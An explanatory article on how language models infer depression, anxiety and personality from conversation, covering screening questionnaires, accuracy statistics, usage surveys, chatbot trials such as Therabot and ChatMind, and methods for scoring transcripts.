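# Language models in mental health screening and emotional support: the risks of inferring psychological attributes from conversation

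## What do screening, emotional support and psychological inference mean here?

Large language models are computer programs that are trained on very large collections of text and write replies to what a person types or says. People use chatbots built on them, such as ChatGPT, for homework, code and recipes, and also to talk about low mood, panic attacks, grief or thoughts of suicide. Researchers, clinicians and software developers have begun to use the same models to estimate from such talk whether the speaker is depressed, anxious or in danger, or has a certain kind of personality.

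Psychological inference means estimating a person's mood, symptoms, disorder, risk or personality from what they say, without asking them directly. The idea is older than chatbots. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) describes earlier attempts to predict personality from Facebook likes, which became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters.

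Screening is a quick test to identify people who may have a condition and need a proper assessment. It is not a diagnosis. For depression, it usually means a questionnaire with a preset cut-off score. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, stress that screening is meant for people whose depression has not been recognised, and that everyone above the cut-off needs a fuller examination. Health authorities disagree about whether screening for depression is worthwhile. When Negeri and colleagues wrote, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended it, but its Canadian and British counterparts did not.

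A chatbot has an emotional-support role when someone uses it for comfort, advice or a chance to talk, whether or not its makers built it for that. Whether the law treats the product as therapy or as a medical device is a separate question.

### Four things a chatbot may do

The most transparent job is to give a known questionnaire in conversation. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes a voice chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that does this with a nine-question depression form, the PHQ-9. HopeBot chats with the user for at most 20 turns, then goes through the nine questions one by one and sorts each answer into one of four grades. If an answer is too vague to grade, it asks again. At the end it tells the user the total and suggests where to find help. In a trial with 132 adults in the United Kingdom and China, the totals agreed closely with those from a form the same people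 had already filled in themselves (a coefficient of 0.91, where 1 is perfect), and 45% of the totals were identical. Participants' memory of their earlier answers may have increased the agreement. The comparison shows only whether the two ways of asking get the same answers.

*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots simpler than HopeBot dominated this research until 2023. These rule-based chatbots follow a fixed decision tree and present standard questionnaires. Language models made it practical to infer symptoms from what people freely say or write. In one study covered by the review, researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two weeks of diary entries by 91 people and compared the models' assessments of depression with PHQ-9 scores. The models could make these assessments even if a diary did not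 mention depression.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, call this passive assessment, in contrast to active assessment, where the model leads the conversation and asks questions. The distinction is useful, but it does not always match what the user knows about the assessment. A model can lead an open-ended interview and draw conclusions about things its questions did not mention. It can also fill in a questionnaire on someone's behalf. In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025), GPT-4o and a smaller version of it read interviews and scored each item of a personality questionnaire. The output looks like a completed form, although the models never asked the person its questions.

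Supporting or counselling someone often involves making inferences about them. Li and colleagues describe PsyChat, a counselling system made of five modules. One classifies what the client is doing in the conversation, another picks a suitable counselling strategy, and the remaining three assemble the input, write candidate replies and choose among them. There is nothing sinister in this design, since a human counsellor also assesses the client before speaking, but it does mean that a client who asks for help is classified in the process of getting it.

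Finally, a chatbot may adapt to a user it has profiled. Many chatbots now keep notes about a user from past conversations, called a memory, and use them in later ones. If the notes record that someone worries a lot, the chatbot may soften its tone or change what it recommends. The user may notice only that the replies are a little more to their liking. Zhu and colleagues list personalised AI among the uses for personality assessment, along with health care and criminal justice.

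The questionnaire differs from the other three jobs because users consent to it. HopeBot's users know they are taking a test, can see the questions and hear the result. When someone asks a chatbot how to sleep before a court hearing, the system may also estimate how anxious they are, and perhaps keep the estimate. The user never requested that inference and may never see it. One product can do several of these jobs in turn. CaiTI, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, screens users along 37 dimensions and then offers them an intervention.

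### What the model estimates, and what to check it against

A model's judgement means little until someone compares it with a reference standard, a measure that researchers already have reason to trust. The right standard depends on what the model is estimating.

The natural way to check an inference about a passing state, such as low mood this week, is a questionnaire about the same days, and three are common. The PHQ-9 records how often, over the past two weeks, each of nine symptoms of depression has bothered the person, and the GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety. The Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS) covers both conditions and also works outside hospitals. In all three, each item scores from 0 to 3, and higher totals mean worse symptoms.

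| Questionnaire | Items | Range of scores | How to read the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 9 on depression | 0–27 | mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15, severe from 20 |
| GAD-7 | 7 on anxiety | 0–21 | mild from 5, moderate from 10, severe from 15 |
| HADS | 7 on anxiety, 7 on depression | 0–21 for each half | 0–7 normal, 8–10 borderline, 11–21 abnormal |

Published research often turns these bands into labels. For instance, *Anxiety, Depression, and Caregiver Burden Among Family Caregivers of Cancer Survivors* calls any score of 8 or more on the anxiety half of the HADS "anxiety". Similarly, in work on language models, "detecting depression" frequently means predicting that someone would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Snaith, who helped to create the HADS, warned in *The Hospital Anxiety And Depression Scale* (2003) that self-assessment scales are valid only for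 screening and that a definitive diagnosis needs a clinical examination.

A trait is a lasting tendency. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) defines personality as "relatively stable and enduring patterns of thought, feeling, and behavior". The standard model of personality, the Big Five, consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, proneness to worry and distress). The BFI-10 measures these traits with ten short statements, two for each trait, which people rate from 1 to 5. Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so their ratings are reversed before scoring. A higher score then means more of the trait, and there is no cut-off score for illness.

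States and traits are easy to confuse in conversation. One BFI-10 statement describes someone who "gets nervous easily", while the first GAD-7 item is about feeling nervous, anxious or on edge in the past two weeks. A placid person waiting for a biopsy result could truthfully score low on the first and high on the second, and a model given only messages from those two weeks would have little evidence for distinguishing the state from the trait. Zhu and colleagues used 555 interviews in which adults talked about recent emotional experiences. Many had been recruited for studies of illness, work stress and other upheavals. Interviews like these contain a lot of information about states, but the study's reference standard measured traits.

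A symptom total alone cannot establish a diagnosable disorder, because the definition includes conditions that the total does not capture. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) states that major depression requires at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days in two weeks, and one of them must be low mood or loss of pleasure. (Thoughts of death or self-harm count however rarely they occur.) The clinician must also rule out a physical cause, normal bereavement and a past manic episode before making the diagnosis. Generalised anxiety disorder requires six months of symptoms, but the GAD-7 asks about only two weeks. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) found that 67% of patients with high scores had been unwell for six months or more, so about a third did not meet the duration requirement.

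The reference standard for diagnosing a disorder is therefore an interview. The best known is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), which follows the criteria in the DSM, the American psychiatric manual. A trained clinician asks set questions, follows up on unclear answers, and judges whether the person meets each criterion. The result is a diagnosis, present or absent, rather than the numerical score a questionnaire gives.

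Acute risk, the chance that someone will harm themselves in the coming hours or days, is the hardest of the targets to check. Ideally, a study would compare its assessments with what people went on to do, but suicide attempts are rare, so this requires a great many participants and a long follow-up. The studies that Morales Gil and colleagues collected use substitutes. Some use the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation, which measures suicidal thoughts, and others use expert opinions on invented cases. In one, three chatbots rated possible replies to people in 24 hypothetical scenarios, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of suicide specialists. This tests whether a model recognises a good reply, which is weak evidence that it would recognise a person in danger.

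A total depression score also cannot replace a measure of suicide or self-harm risk. Someone who reports thoughts of death or self-harm nearly every day, but no other symptom, scores 3 on the PHQ-9, which counts as minimal depression.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable, because someone who weighs 70 kilos will see 75 every time, but its readings are wrong.

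Researchers test a questionnaire's reliability by giving it to the same people twice. Kroenke and colleagues had interviewers telephone patients within 48 hours to repeat the PHQ-9. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, and their averages were 5.08 and 5.03.

Correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If ten people weigh themselves on the faulty scale and on a good one, the correlation between the two sets of readings is exactly 1, because heavier people still get higher readings, even though every reading from the faulty scale is wrong. So a high correlation does not show that the scores are right. Squaring r gives the share of the variation that the two sets have in common, which is about 7% for an r of 0.27 and about 56% for an r of 0.75.

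Spitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, and the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, without its self-harm item. A model that detected only general distress could therefore match both questionnaires fairly well. Yet anxiety and depression are not always equally severe in the same patient. Of 169 patients with severe anxiety scores, 99 did not have severe depression scores.

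Like the scale, language models can be reliable without being valid. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, three runs of a small GPT model gave practically identical scores for conscientiousness (a reliability coefficient of 1.00), but the best correlation any model achieved with people's own scores on that trait was 0.25. With a correlation that low, the models would often rank people in the wrong order, whereas the scale would still rank them correctly by weight.

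Simple agreement can mislead as well, because two judges will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each call 90 people out of 100 "not depressed" and 10 "depressed". Even if they choose at random, they will agree on about 82 people. If they actually agree on 91, that is 9 more than chance would give, out of a possible 18, so kappa is 9/18, or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, kappa was generally below 0.10, even though the models mostly came within one point of people's own BFI-10 answers on a five-point scale.

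### Sensitivity, specificity and the people a test flags

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. In the original PHQ-9 study, interviewers who had not seen the scores diagnosed major depression in 41 of 580 patients. Of those 41, 36 scored 10 or more, so the sensitivity was 88%. Of the other 539, 472 scored below 10, so the specificity was also 88%.

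Sensitivity and specificity both change with the cut-off score. Negeri and colleagues pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies that compared the PHQ-9 with clinicians' interviews such as the SCID. A cut-off of 5 correctly identified 98% of people with major depression but only 53% of people without it. At a cut-off of 15, the figures were 52% and 96%. The usual cut-off of 10 gave 85% for both, the highest combined total. The researchers see no clinical reason to prefer 10 on that basis, since the right choice depends on the harm done by missed cases and false alarms.

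Measured accuracy also depends on the reference standard. With the PHQ-9 cut-off held at 10, sensitivity was 85% against interviews by clinicians, 74% against a brief interview called the MINI, and 64% against other scripted interviews that leave no room for clinical judgement. Negeri and colleagues explain that the MINI and the scripted interviews wrongly label more people as depressed, and the PHQ-9 then appears to miss them. Any accuracy figure for a language model likewise depends on who, or what, supplied the answers treated as correct.

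The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is the most relevant measure for someone who gets a positive result. In the original PHQ-9 study, the test flagged 103 patients, and 36 of them (35%) had major depression. Another 34 had a milder depressive disorder. The GAD-7 had a sensitivity of 89%, a specificity of 82% and a positive predictive value of 29%.

These values are low because most of the people tested did not have the condition, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. Negeri and colleagues calculated that when 25% of people have major depression, 65% of those flagged by the PHQ-9 have it, but when 5% do, only 23% of those flagged have it. In the second case, among 1,000 people, the test would flag about 43 of the 50 who are depressed and about 143 of the 950 who are not.

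Two field studies that checked the PHQ-9 against the SCID show that prevalence can affect the test's positive predictive value more than its accuracy does. In *PHQ-9 and PHQ-2 for Screening Depression in Chinese Rural Elderly*, specificity at a cut-off of 10 was 95% and the positive predictive value was 53%. In *Criterion-related validity and reliability of the Urdu version*, a study of pregnant women in Pakistan, specificity was lower, at 89%, but the predictive value was higher, at 75%. This is mainly because about 26% of the women were depressed, compared with roughly 6% of the Chinese sample, though sensitivity was also somewhat better in Pakistan.

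A chatbot open to everyone is closer to the Chinese case than to the Pakistani one. The World Health Organization estimates that depression affects about 3.8% of the world's population. At that rate, four of every five people flagged by a test as accurate as the PHQ-9 would not have depression.

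## Where are chatbots used for emotional support, and do they help?

Most people who turn to a chatbot for comfort use a general product such as ChatGPT. Developers did not create these products to deliver mental health care, as the American Psychological Association (2025) points out in a health advisory. Most trials of whether chatbots help have instead tested apps made for that purpose.

### How many people use chatbots this way, and why

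In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults what they use chatbots for. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in ten named emotional support and a smaller share named companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five said they get emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). About half of all adults surveyed did not use chatbots, so one in ten adults is roughly one in five users.

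McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 12% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and 16% had used one for casual conversation. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found higher use among Americans aged 12 to 21. In that group, 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, had sought a chatbot's help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). Most of these users called the advice helpful, and nearly two-thirds had never told anyone about it (KPRC Click2Houston, *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults*, 2026). Use seems far lower in England, where a survey found that nearly 3% of adolescents had used chatbots for mental health support, with much higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people (Sandle, *AI chatbots are becoming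 part of teenage mental health support*, 2026).

Surveys of adults disagree even more. Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* found that 22% of American adults had ever used AI for mental-health support, half of them in the past 30 days. A survey of 507 adults for George Mason University put the share at 53.6%, with about 15% using it daily, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. Wording probably explains part of the gap. The George Mason question covered managing "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs", so someone who once requested a breathing exercise before an exam could say yes without thinking of it as emotional support. The question in a British survey was broader still because it included social interaction, and one in three adults said yes, with one in 25 reporting daily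 use, according to AI Productivity's *One in Three UK Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Emotional Support*.

Percentages also depend on whether they cover all adults or only those who use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study of AI users in which nearly a third used generative AI for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Among those with severe psychological distress, almost half did. There are hardly any estimates for people already in treatment, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German clinic.

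Cost is one reason people turn to chatbots. In a US survey by West Health and Gallup, 27% of people who had recently used AI for health information said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not (HealthDay, *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*, 2026). But the survey covered physical as well as mental health, so it doesn't show how many people choose a chatbot because therapy is too expensive.

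Therapists are also scarce. The United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for each available provider, according to Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites average waits of more than three months for mental health services. Waits vary a great deal by place and service. At NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression, the median wait for treatment is 21 days, according to NHS statistics quoted in *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

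Stigma is harder to measure. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more and worried less about being judged when they believed they were talking to a computer. Many people with mental illness also prefer to handle their problems alone. Stigma and this preference could both explain why the young Americans in the RAND study were secretive, though some may have thought there was nothing worth mentioning.

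Most users seem to have someone else to talk to. In Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, 74% said that without a chatbot they would still have someone to talk to, usually friends and family, while 17% said they would not. The sample was small (353 people), but Sandle also describes English adolescents using chatbots in addition to other help. A chatbot could help or harm the 17% most, and we can learn little about them from an average over all users.

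### What the products infer about their users

A program can comfort people without inferring anything about them. About sixty years ago, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which picked a keyword out of each message and turned it into a question. If someone mentioned their mother, ELIZA replied with a question about her. Weizenbaum was surprised that users found the replies empathetic.

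The best-known therapy app, Woebot, launched in 2017 and delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It seems to have relied on scripts to the end. Scripted apps have to infer what a message is about before choosing the next step, but they can only draw conclusions from a short list that the developers wrote in advance. This makes it easier to ensure that users get the intended exercises. It also makes the conversation stilted, according to *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*.

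Woebot's makers closed the app in 2025. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the closure to uncertainty about regulation and to a growing preference for apps that generate their replies. Two other early products, Wysa and Youper, now combine scripts with generated text.

Limbic Care, a newer CBT app, makes far more inferences. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between the user and the language model. The software checks every incoming message for signs of crisis and directs the user to crisis services if it finds any. It also checks the model's replies before the user sees them. In the app's "guided sessions", separate classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) estimate the user's psychological state from the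 conversation, and the app recommends exercises to match.

ChatMind, the therapy app that Kuta and colleagues tested, relies more on asking. It uses solution-focused therapy, a short and practical method, so each session starts with the user's problem and what they hope to get from the conversation, and the chatbot then helps them find a small next step. It still makes one inference without asking. If it detects language about self-harm or suicide, it refers the user to a national helpline.

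General chatbots can respond to a user's mood without a separate classifier. If a user writes that they have not slept since a funeral, the model's reply depends on an inference about how they feel. The user is not given a score, but a chatbot with memory may keep a note of the conversation. Much the same applies to companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes Replika as the most popular companion chatbot in the United States.

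Clinical intake, the process of deciding who needs care and how soon, does not require inferring symptoms from free conversation. NHS Talking Therapies relies on questionnaires, and McFadyen and colleagues give 10 on the PHQ-9 and 8 on the GAD-7 as typical thresholds. A chatbot such as HopeBot could administer these questionnaires.

### How much testing has there been?

A review by Hua, Siddals, Ma and others in *World Psychiatry* sorted 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 into three stages: technical tests, small trials of whether people will use the chatbot, and tests of whether it reduces symptoms. Only 16% of the studies of language-model chatbots had reached the last stage, and 77% were still in early validation. Across all types of chatbot, 47% of studies had tested for symptom reduction. The 16% figure is widely quoted as the share of language-model chatbots for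 mental health that have been rigorously tested for effectiveness. SmarterArticles traces that claim from a preprint of April 2026 to this review.

The 16% is a share of published studies, but the popular version treats it as a share of products. These are very different measures, because ChatGPT may appear in dozens of studies, while an app that no researcher has examined appears in none. The figure also does not measure how many of the tests found a benefit, and it stops in 2024, before the trials described below appeared.

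### What the trials found

The broadest summary of the evidence is *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026), which pooled the results of 39 randomised trials. It found that chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.31 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions did, and anxiety by 0.28. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. The depression result means that the average chatbot user ends up with milder symptoms than about 62% of the comparison group. On the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression scale, the difference is about two points if scores have a standard deviation of 6.

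The benefit for depression varied by group, with an effect size of 0.64 in people with a clinical condition, 0.34 in people with milder problems and 0.07, or almost none, in everyone else. This is unsurprising, because people with few symptoms have little room to improve, but it matters for products that anyone can download. The clinical group included people with diabetes, arthritis and chronic pain as well as people with depression.

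These averages warrant caution. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials as being at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew whether they had a chatbot and then rated their own symptoms. Statistical tests suggested that some unfavourable results on depression were never published. Most of the chatbots chose from prewritten replies. Only eight trials tested generative chatbots, and their pooled effect was not statistically significant, though so few trials could easily have missed a real benefit.

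Two smaller meta-analyses from 2026 found similar effects on depression, but the results for anxiety were less encouraging. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies, but only 0.03 on anxiety across eight, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials with 2,220 people and found an effect of 0.46 on depression, but the confidence interval runs from a harm of 0.10 to a benefit of 1.02. The trials differed so much that a new one could plausibly find anything from a moderate harm to a very large benefit.

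### Therabot and the waiting list

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained on examples of good psychotherapy. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, describes a trial of 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and randomly assigned them to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that symptoms among Therabot's users fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders.

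These percentages describe the users' total change, including any that Therabot didn't cause. People tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway. Suppose two groups both start with an average of 16 on the PHQ-9, and the chatbot group drops to 8 while the waiting group drops to 13. The chatbot group's average has halved, but it would probably have fallen by three of those eight points without the chatbot, so the effect of offering it is five points.

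When a trial randomly assigns people to a chatbot or a waiting list, the two groups should be alike at the start. Time, natural recovery and the tendency to sign up on a bad day affect both groups, so if the chatbot group still does better, something about being given the chatbot made the difference.

The comparison with a waiting list cannot show what helped Therabot's users. They received prompts to write about how they felt, had something new to try, and knew that the researchers hoped it would work. A diary with reminders might have produced some of the same benefit. People on a waiting list know that they are missing out, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect treatment soon. Both effects make the chatbot look better. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between trials with waiting lists and trials with other comparison groups, but the trials varied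 in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence that the choice of comparison group doesn't matter.

### Comparisons with a workbook and with ChatGPT

Comparing a chatbot with another useful activity is a stricter test of whether it helps. McFadyen and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes Limbic Care, randomly assigned 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores to the app or to a digital workbook. Both provided the same CBT course for six weeks. The app group opened their program 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but symptoms of anxiety and depression fell by similar amounts in both groups.

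This result does not fit well with the idea that more engagement means more benefit. Anxiety did fall more among users who chose the app's guided sessions, which are the part that relies on psychological inference, but those users may have been more motivated from the start. The trial also had no untreated group, so it cannot separate the benefit of CBT exercises from ordinary recovery.

Kuta and colleagues ran one of the few trials that included a general chatbot. They randomly assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. They told the ChatGPT group to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. Compared with no intervention, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, fell by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. They found no significant effect of either chatbot on anxiety,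 well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire.

The trial was too small to show that ChatGPT is as good as a therapy app. The researchers planned it as a pilot, with enough people to detect only a very large effect. Only 17 of the 44 people assigned to ChatMind completed all their sessions, compared with 38 of 60 for ChatGPT. The group without a chatbot also knew that it would get ChatMind afterwards, so it was effectively a waiting list. Still, the result does not support the assumption that a purpose-built app must work better than a general one.

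### Do the results carry over to everyday use?

Sohn and colleagues report that staff supervising Therabot's users stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore measured the effect of a chatbot together with a team of clinicians, whereas people who confide in ChatGPT usually have no clinician monitoring the conversation. Dartmouth's researchers themselves warn that generative AI can become dangerous in a mental health crisis without such oversight.

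Trial participants also differ from ordinary users. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves. These precautions are sensible, but they remove many of the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous. Nobody screens users outside a trial, and Gawel reports that severely distressed people are especially likely to seek this kind of help. Most trials may also miss harm if it occurs, since 23 of the 39 in Sohn and colleagues' review reported no systematic safety monitoring.

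The trial by Kuta and colleagues is still modest evidence that general chatbots can help, at least when adults outside psychiatric care use them briefly and on a schedule. The Therabot results are also relevant because they show that generated conversation can be part of something that works. Neither trial shows what happens to a person who talks to a chatbot for hours a day over several months.

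### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, rather than symptoms. Participants used a chatbot that communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice. Their conversations were personal, non-personal or on any subject they liked.

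People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and socialised less. Chatbot use may make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with friends, but lonely people also have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely decided for themselves how long to talk, so the trial provides no stronger evidence than a survey about the effects of longer use. The random assignment does support the narrower conclusion that the form and subject of the conversations affected how people fared.

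In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, 39% of Americans said that using chatbots for loneliness does more to hurt people, and 19% said it does more to help. For stress, the figures were 29% and 22%. The survey covered the general public, including people who have never used a chatbot, whereas most of the young users in the RAND study said the advice had helped them. Determining whether chatbots help or hurt lonely people would take a trial that randomly assigns how much people use a chatbot, includes a group that does not use one, and lasts much longer than four weeks.

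## How does a language model turn a conversation into a psychological judgement?

Five methods are common, and they differ in how much of the judgement they leave to the language model. An invented example helps to compare them. Suppose a chatbot asks a 68-year-old woman how her week has been, and she answers aloud:

> "Erm, not too bad. My sister's in hospital, so I've been waking at four most nights, going over, erm, what the doctor told us. I didn't go to choir, I couldn't face it. Next door bring me soup, which is kind. I'll be fine once she's home."

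The scores that the methods give her below are invented too.

### From a transcript to a score

The simplest method is zero-shot scoring, in which the developer puts the transcript into a prompt and asks for a score without giving any examples. On the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS), the model might return 12 out of 21 for anxiety and 7 for depression. Only what the model learned about the scale in training connects these numbers to real HADS scores, so it could rank people sensibly and still score everyone several points too high.

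Chain-of-thought prompting makes the model write out intermediate steps before it gives a score. Each piece of text a language model produces depends on everything before it, so a list of symptoms can influence the score that follows. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt of this kind. The model must look for signs of anxiety and depression, then for features of speech such as hesitation, then estimate both HADS scores, and finally cite the keywords that influenced them. For the woman above, the model might list her early waking and her worry about the doctor's words under anxiety, list the missed choir practice under depression, and then note two hesitations.

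This kind of guided reasoning seems to help. The method in *Dep-LLM* (2026), which leads a model through the evidence in a structured way, classified depression better than plain zero-shot prompting with all 21 language models tested. Li and colleagues describe PsyCoT, a version for live conversation in which the model interprets each answer, updates its hypothesis about the person and then chooses the next question.

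*Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) divided the work between a language model and an ordinary statistical formula. The researchers used 186 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a public collection in which people from the Los Angeles area talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a hidden experimenter. The participants had also filled in the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 that omits the question about self-harm and is scored from 0 to 24. For each interview, the model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 23 separate questions, each with a number from 0 to 10. Eight questions cover the symptoms in the PHQ-8, five cover features of language such as negative tone, and ten cover distorted thinking, such as expecting one failure to lead to many more.

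A linear regression then turns the 23 ratings into a predicted score:

predicted PHQ-8 = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₂₃x₂₃

Each x is a rating and each b is a weight. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced the real scores of 140 people, then applied the formula to other people. The woman in the example might get 7 for sleep problems, 5 for loss of interest and 0 for appetite, which she doesn't mention. The formula therefore treats a symptom that never came up the same as one she doesn't have.

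For 46 other people in DAIC-WOZ, the predictions were wrong by 2.91 points on average. For 86 people from E-DAIC, a later collection in which Ellie runs automatically, the average error was 2.86. When the researchers asked the model just one question, about how severe the person's symptoms were, and converted the answer to the PHQ-8 scale with the same kind of formula, the errors rose to 3.51 and 3.87. With ten questions about irrelevant subjects such as food and music, the errors were above 5.

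The detailed questions therefore seem to have improved the predictions. But both test groups were small, and rewording the prompt raised the error in the first group from 2.91 to 3.22. Errors of this size also matter near a cut-off, because someone with a true score of 8 could easily be given an 11, above the usual threshold of 10.

Another method uses text embeddings instead of a list of symptoms. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding of "Waking at four most nights" would be close to those of other people's complaints about insomnia, although the woman never uses that word. Researchers can then fit a regression that predicts questionnaire scores from the embeddings.

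The main difficulty is that few interviews have known scores. The encoder used in *EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) produces 4,096 numbers for each thing a client says, but DAIC-WOZ has only 107 interviews for training, so a formula can easily fit coincidences in the data. *EmoTrack* therefore combines embeddings with the 23 ratings that Lee and colleagues devised, and trains a network to detect evidence of each PHQ-8 symptom separately. In tests on DAIC-WOZ, its average error was 12.5% lower than that of Lee and colleagues' method.

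Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples with known scores. In *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*, Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small German model to score nine symptoms from 0 to 6, as a clinician would. They used interviews with 65 patients and added 61 synthetic interviews to supply scores that were rare among the patients. Depending on the symptom, the model came within one point of the correct score 79 to 88% of the time, but was exactly right only 35 to 49% of the time.

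Weber and colleagues report that fine-tuning reduced large errors by 75%, but this is a weak comparison because the original model gave every symptom a 0. Always guessing the average score would have been more accurate than that, with an average error of 1.7 points. The fine-tuned model's average error was 0.83, about half as large. However, some of the test interviews were synthetic, so its accuracy with real patients may differ.

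Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, they fine-tuned a model on the first week of real conversations from 3,111 users who had filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Few of these users had low scores, so the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate scores for users who had not filled in the questionnaire, and kept the conversations it rated as mild. They then used their own model to label more conversations across the whole range of scores.

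For 422 other users, the final model's average error was 3.98 points, and its estimates tended to be too close to the middle. Of 29 users with minimal symptoms, it placed one in the correct band and 18 in the mild band. Training a model to keep its errors small commonly has this effect, because an estimate near the average is the safest when a conversation contains little evidence. The average Ash user scored about 16, so if the woman in the example really had a PHQ-9 score of 4, this model would probably score her several points too high.

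### Which cues carry the signal?

A model's judgement appears to depend most on what people say about their mood and daily life. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the ratings that correlated most strongly with the predicted score were low mood (0.89), negative tone (0.83) and poor sleep (0.82). However, a model may miss depression if it takes coping language literally. For example, "I'll be fine once she's home" could be a realistic expectation or an attempt to hide distress.

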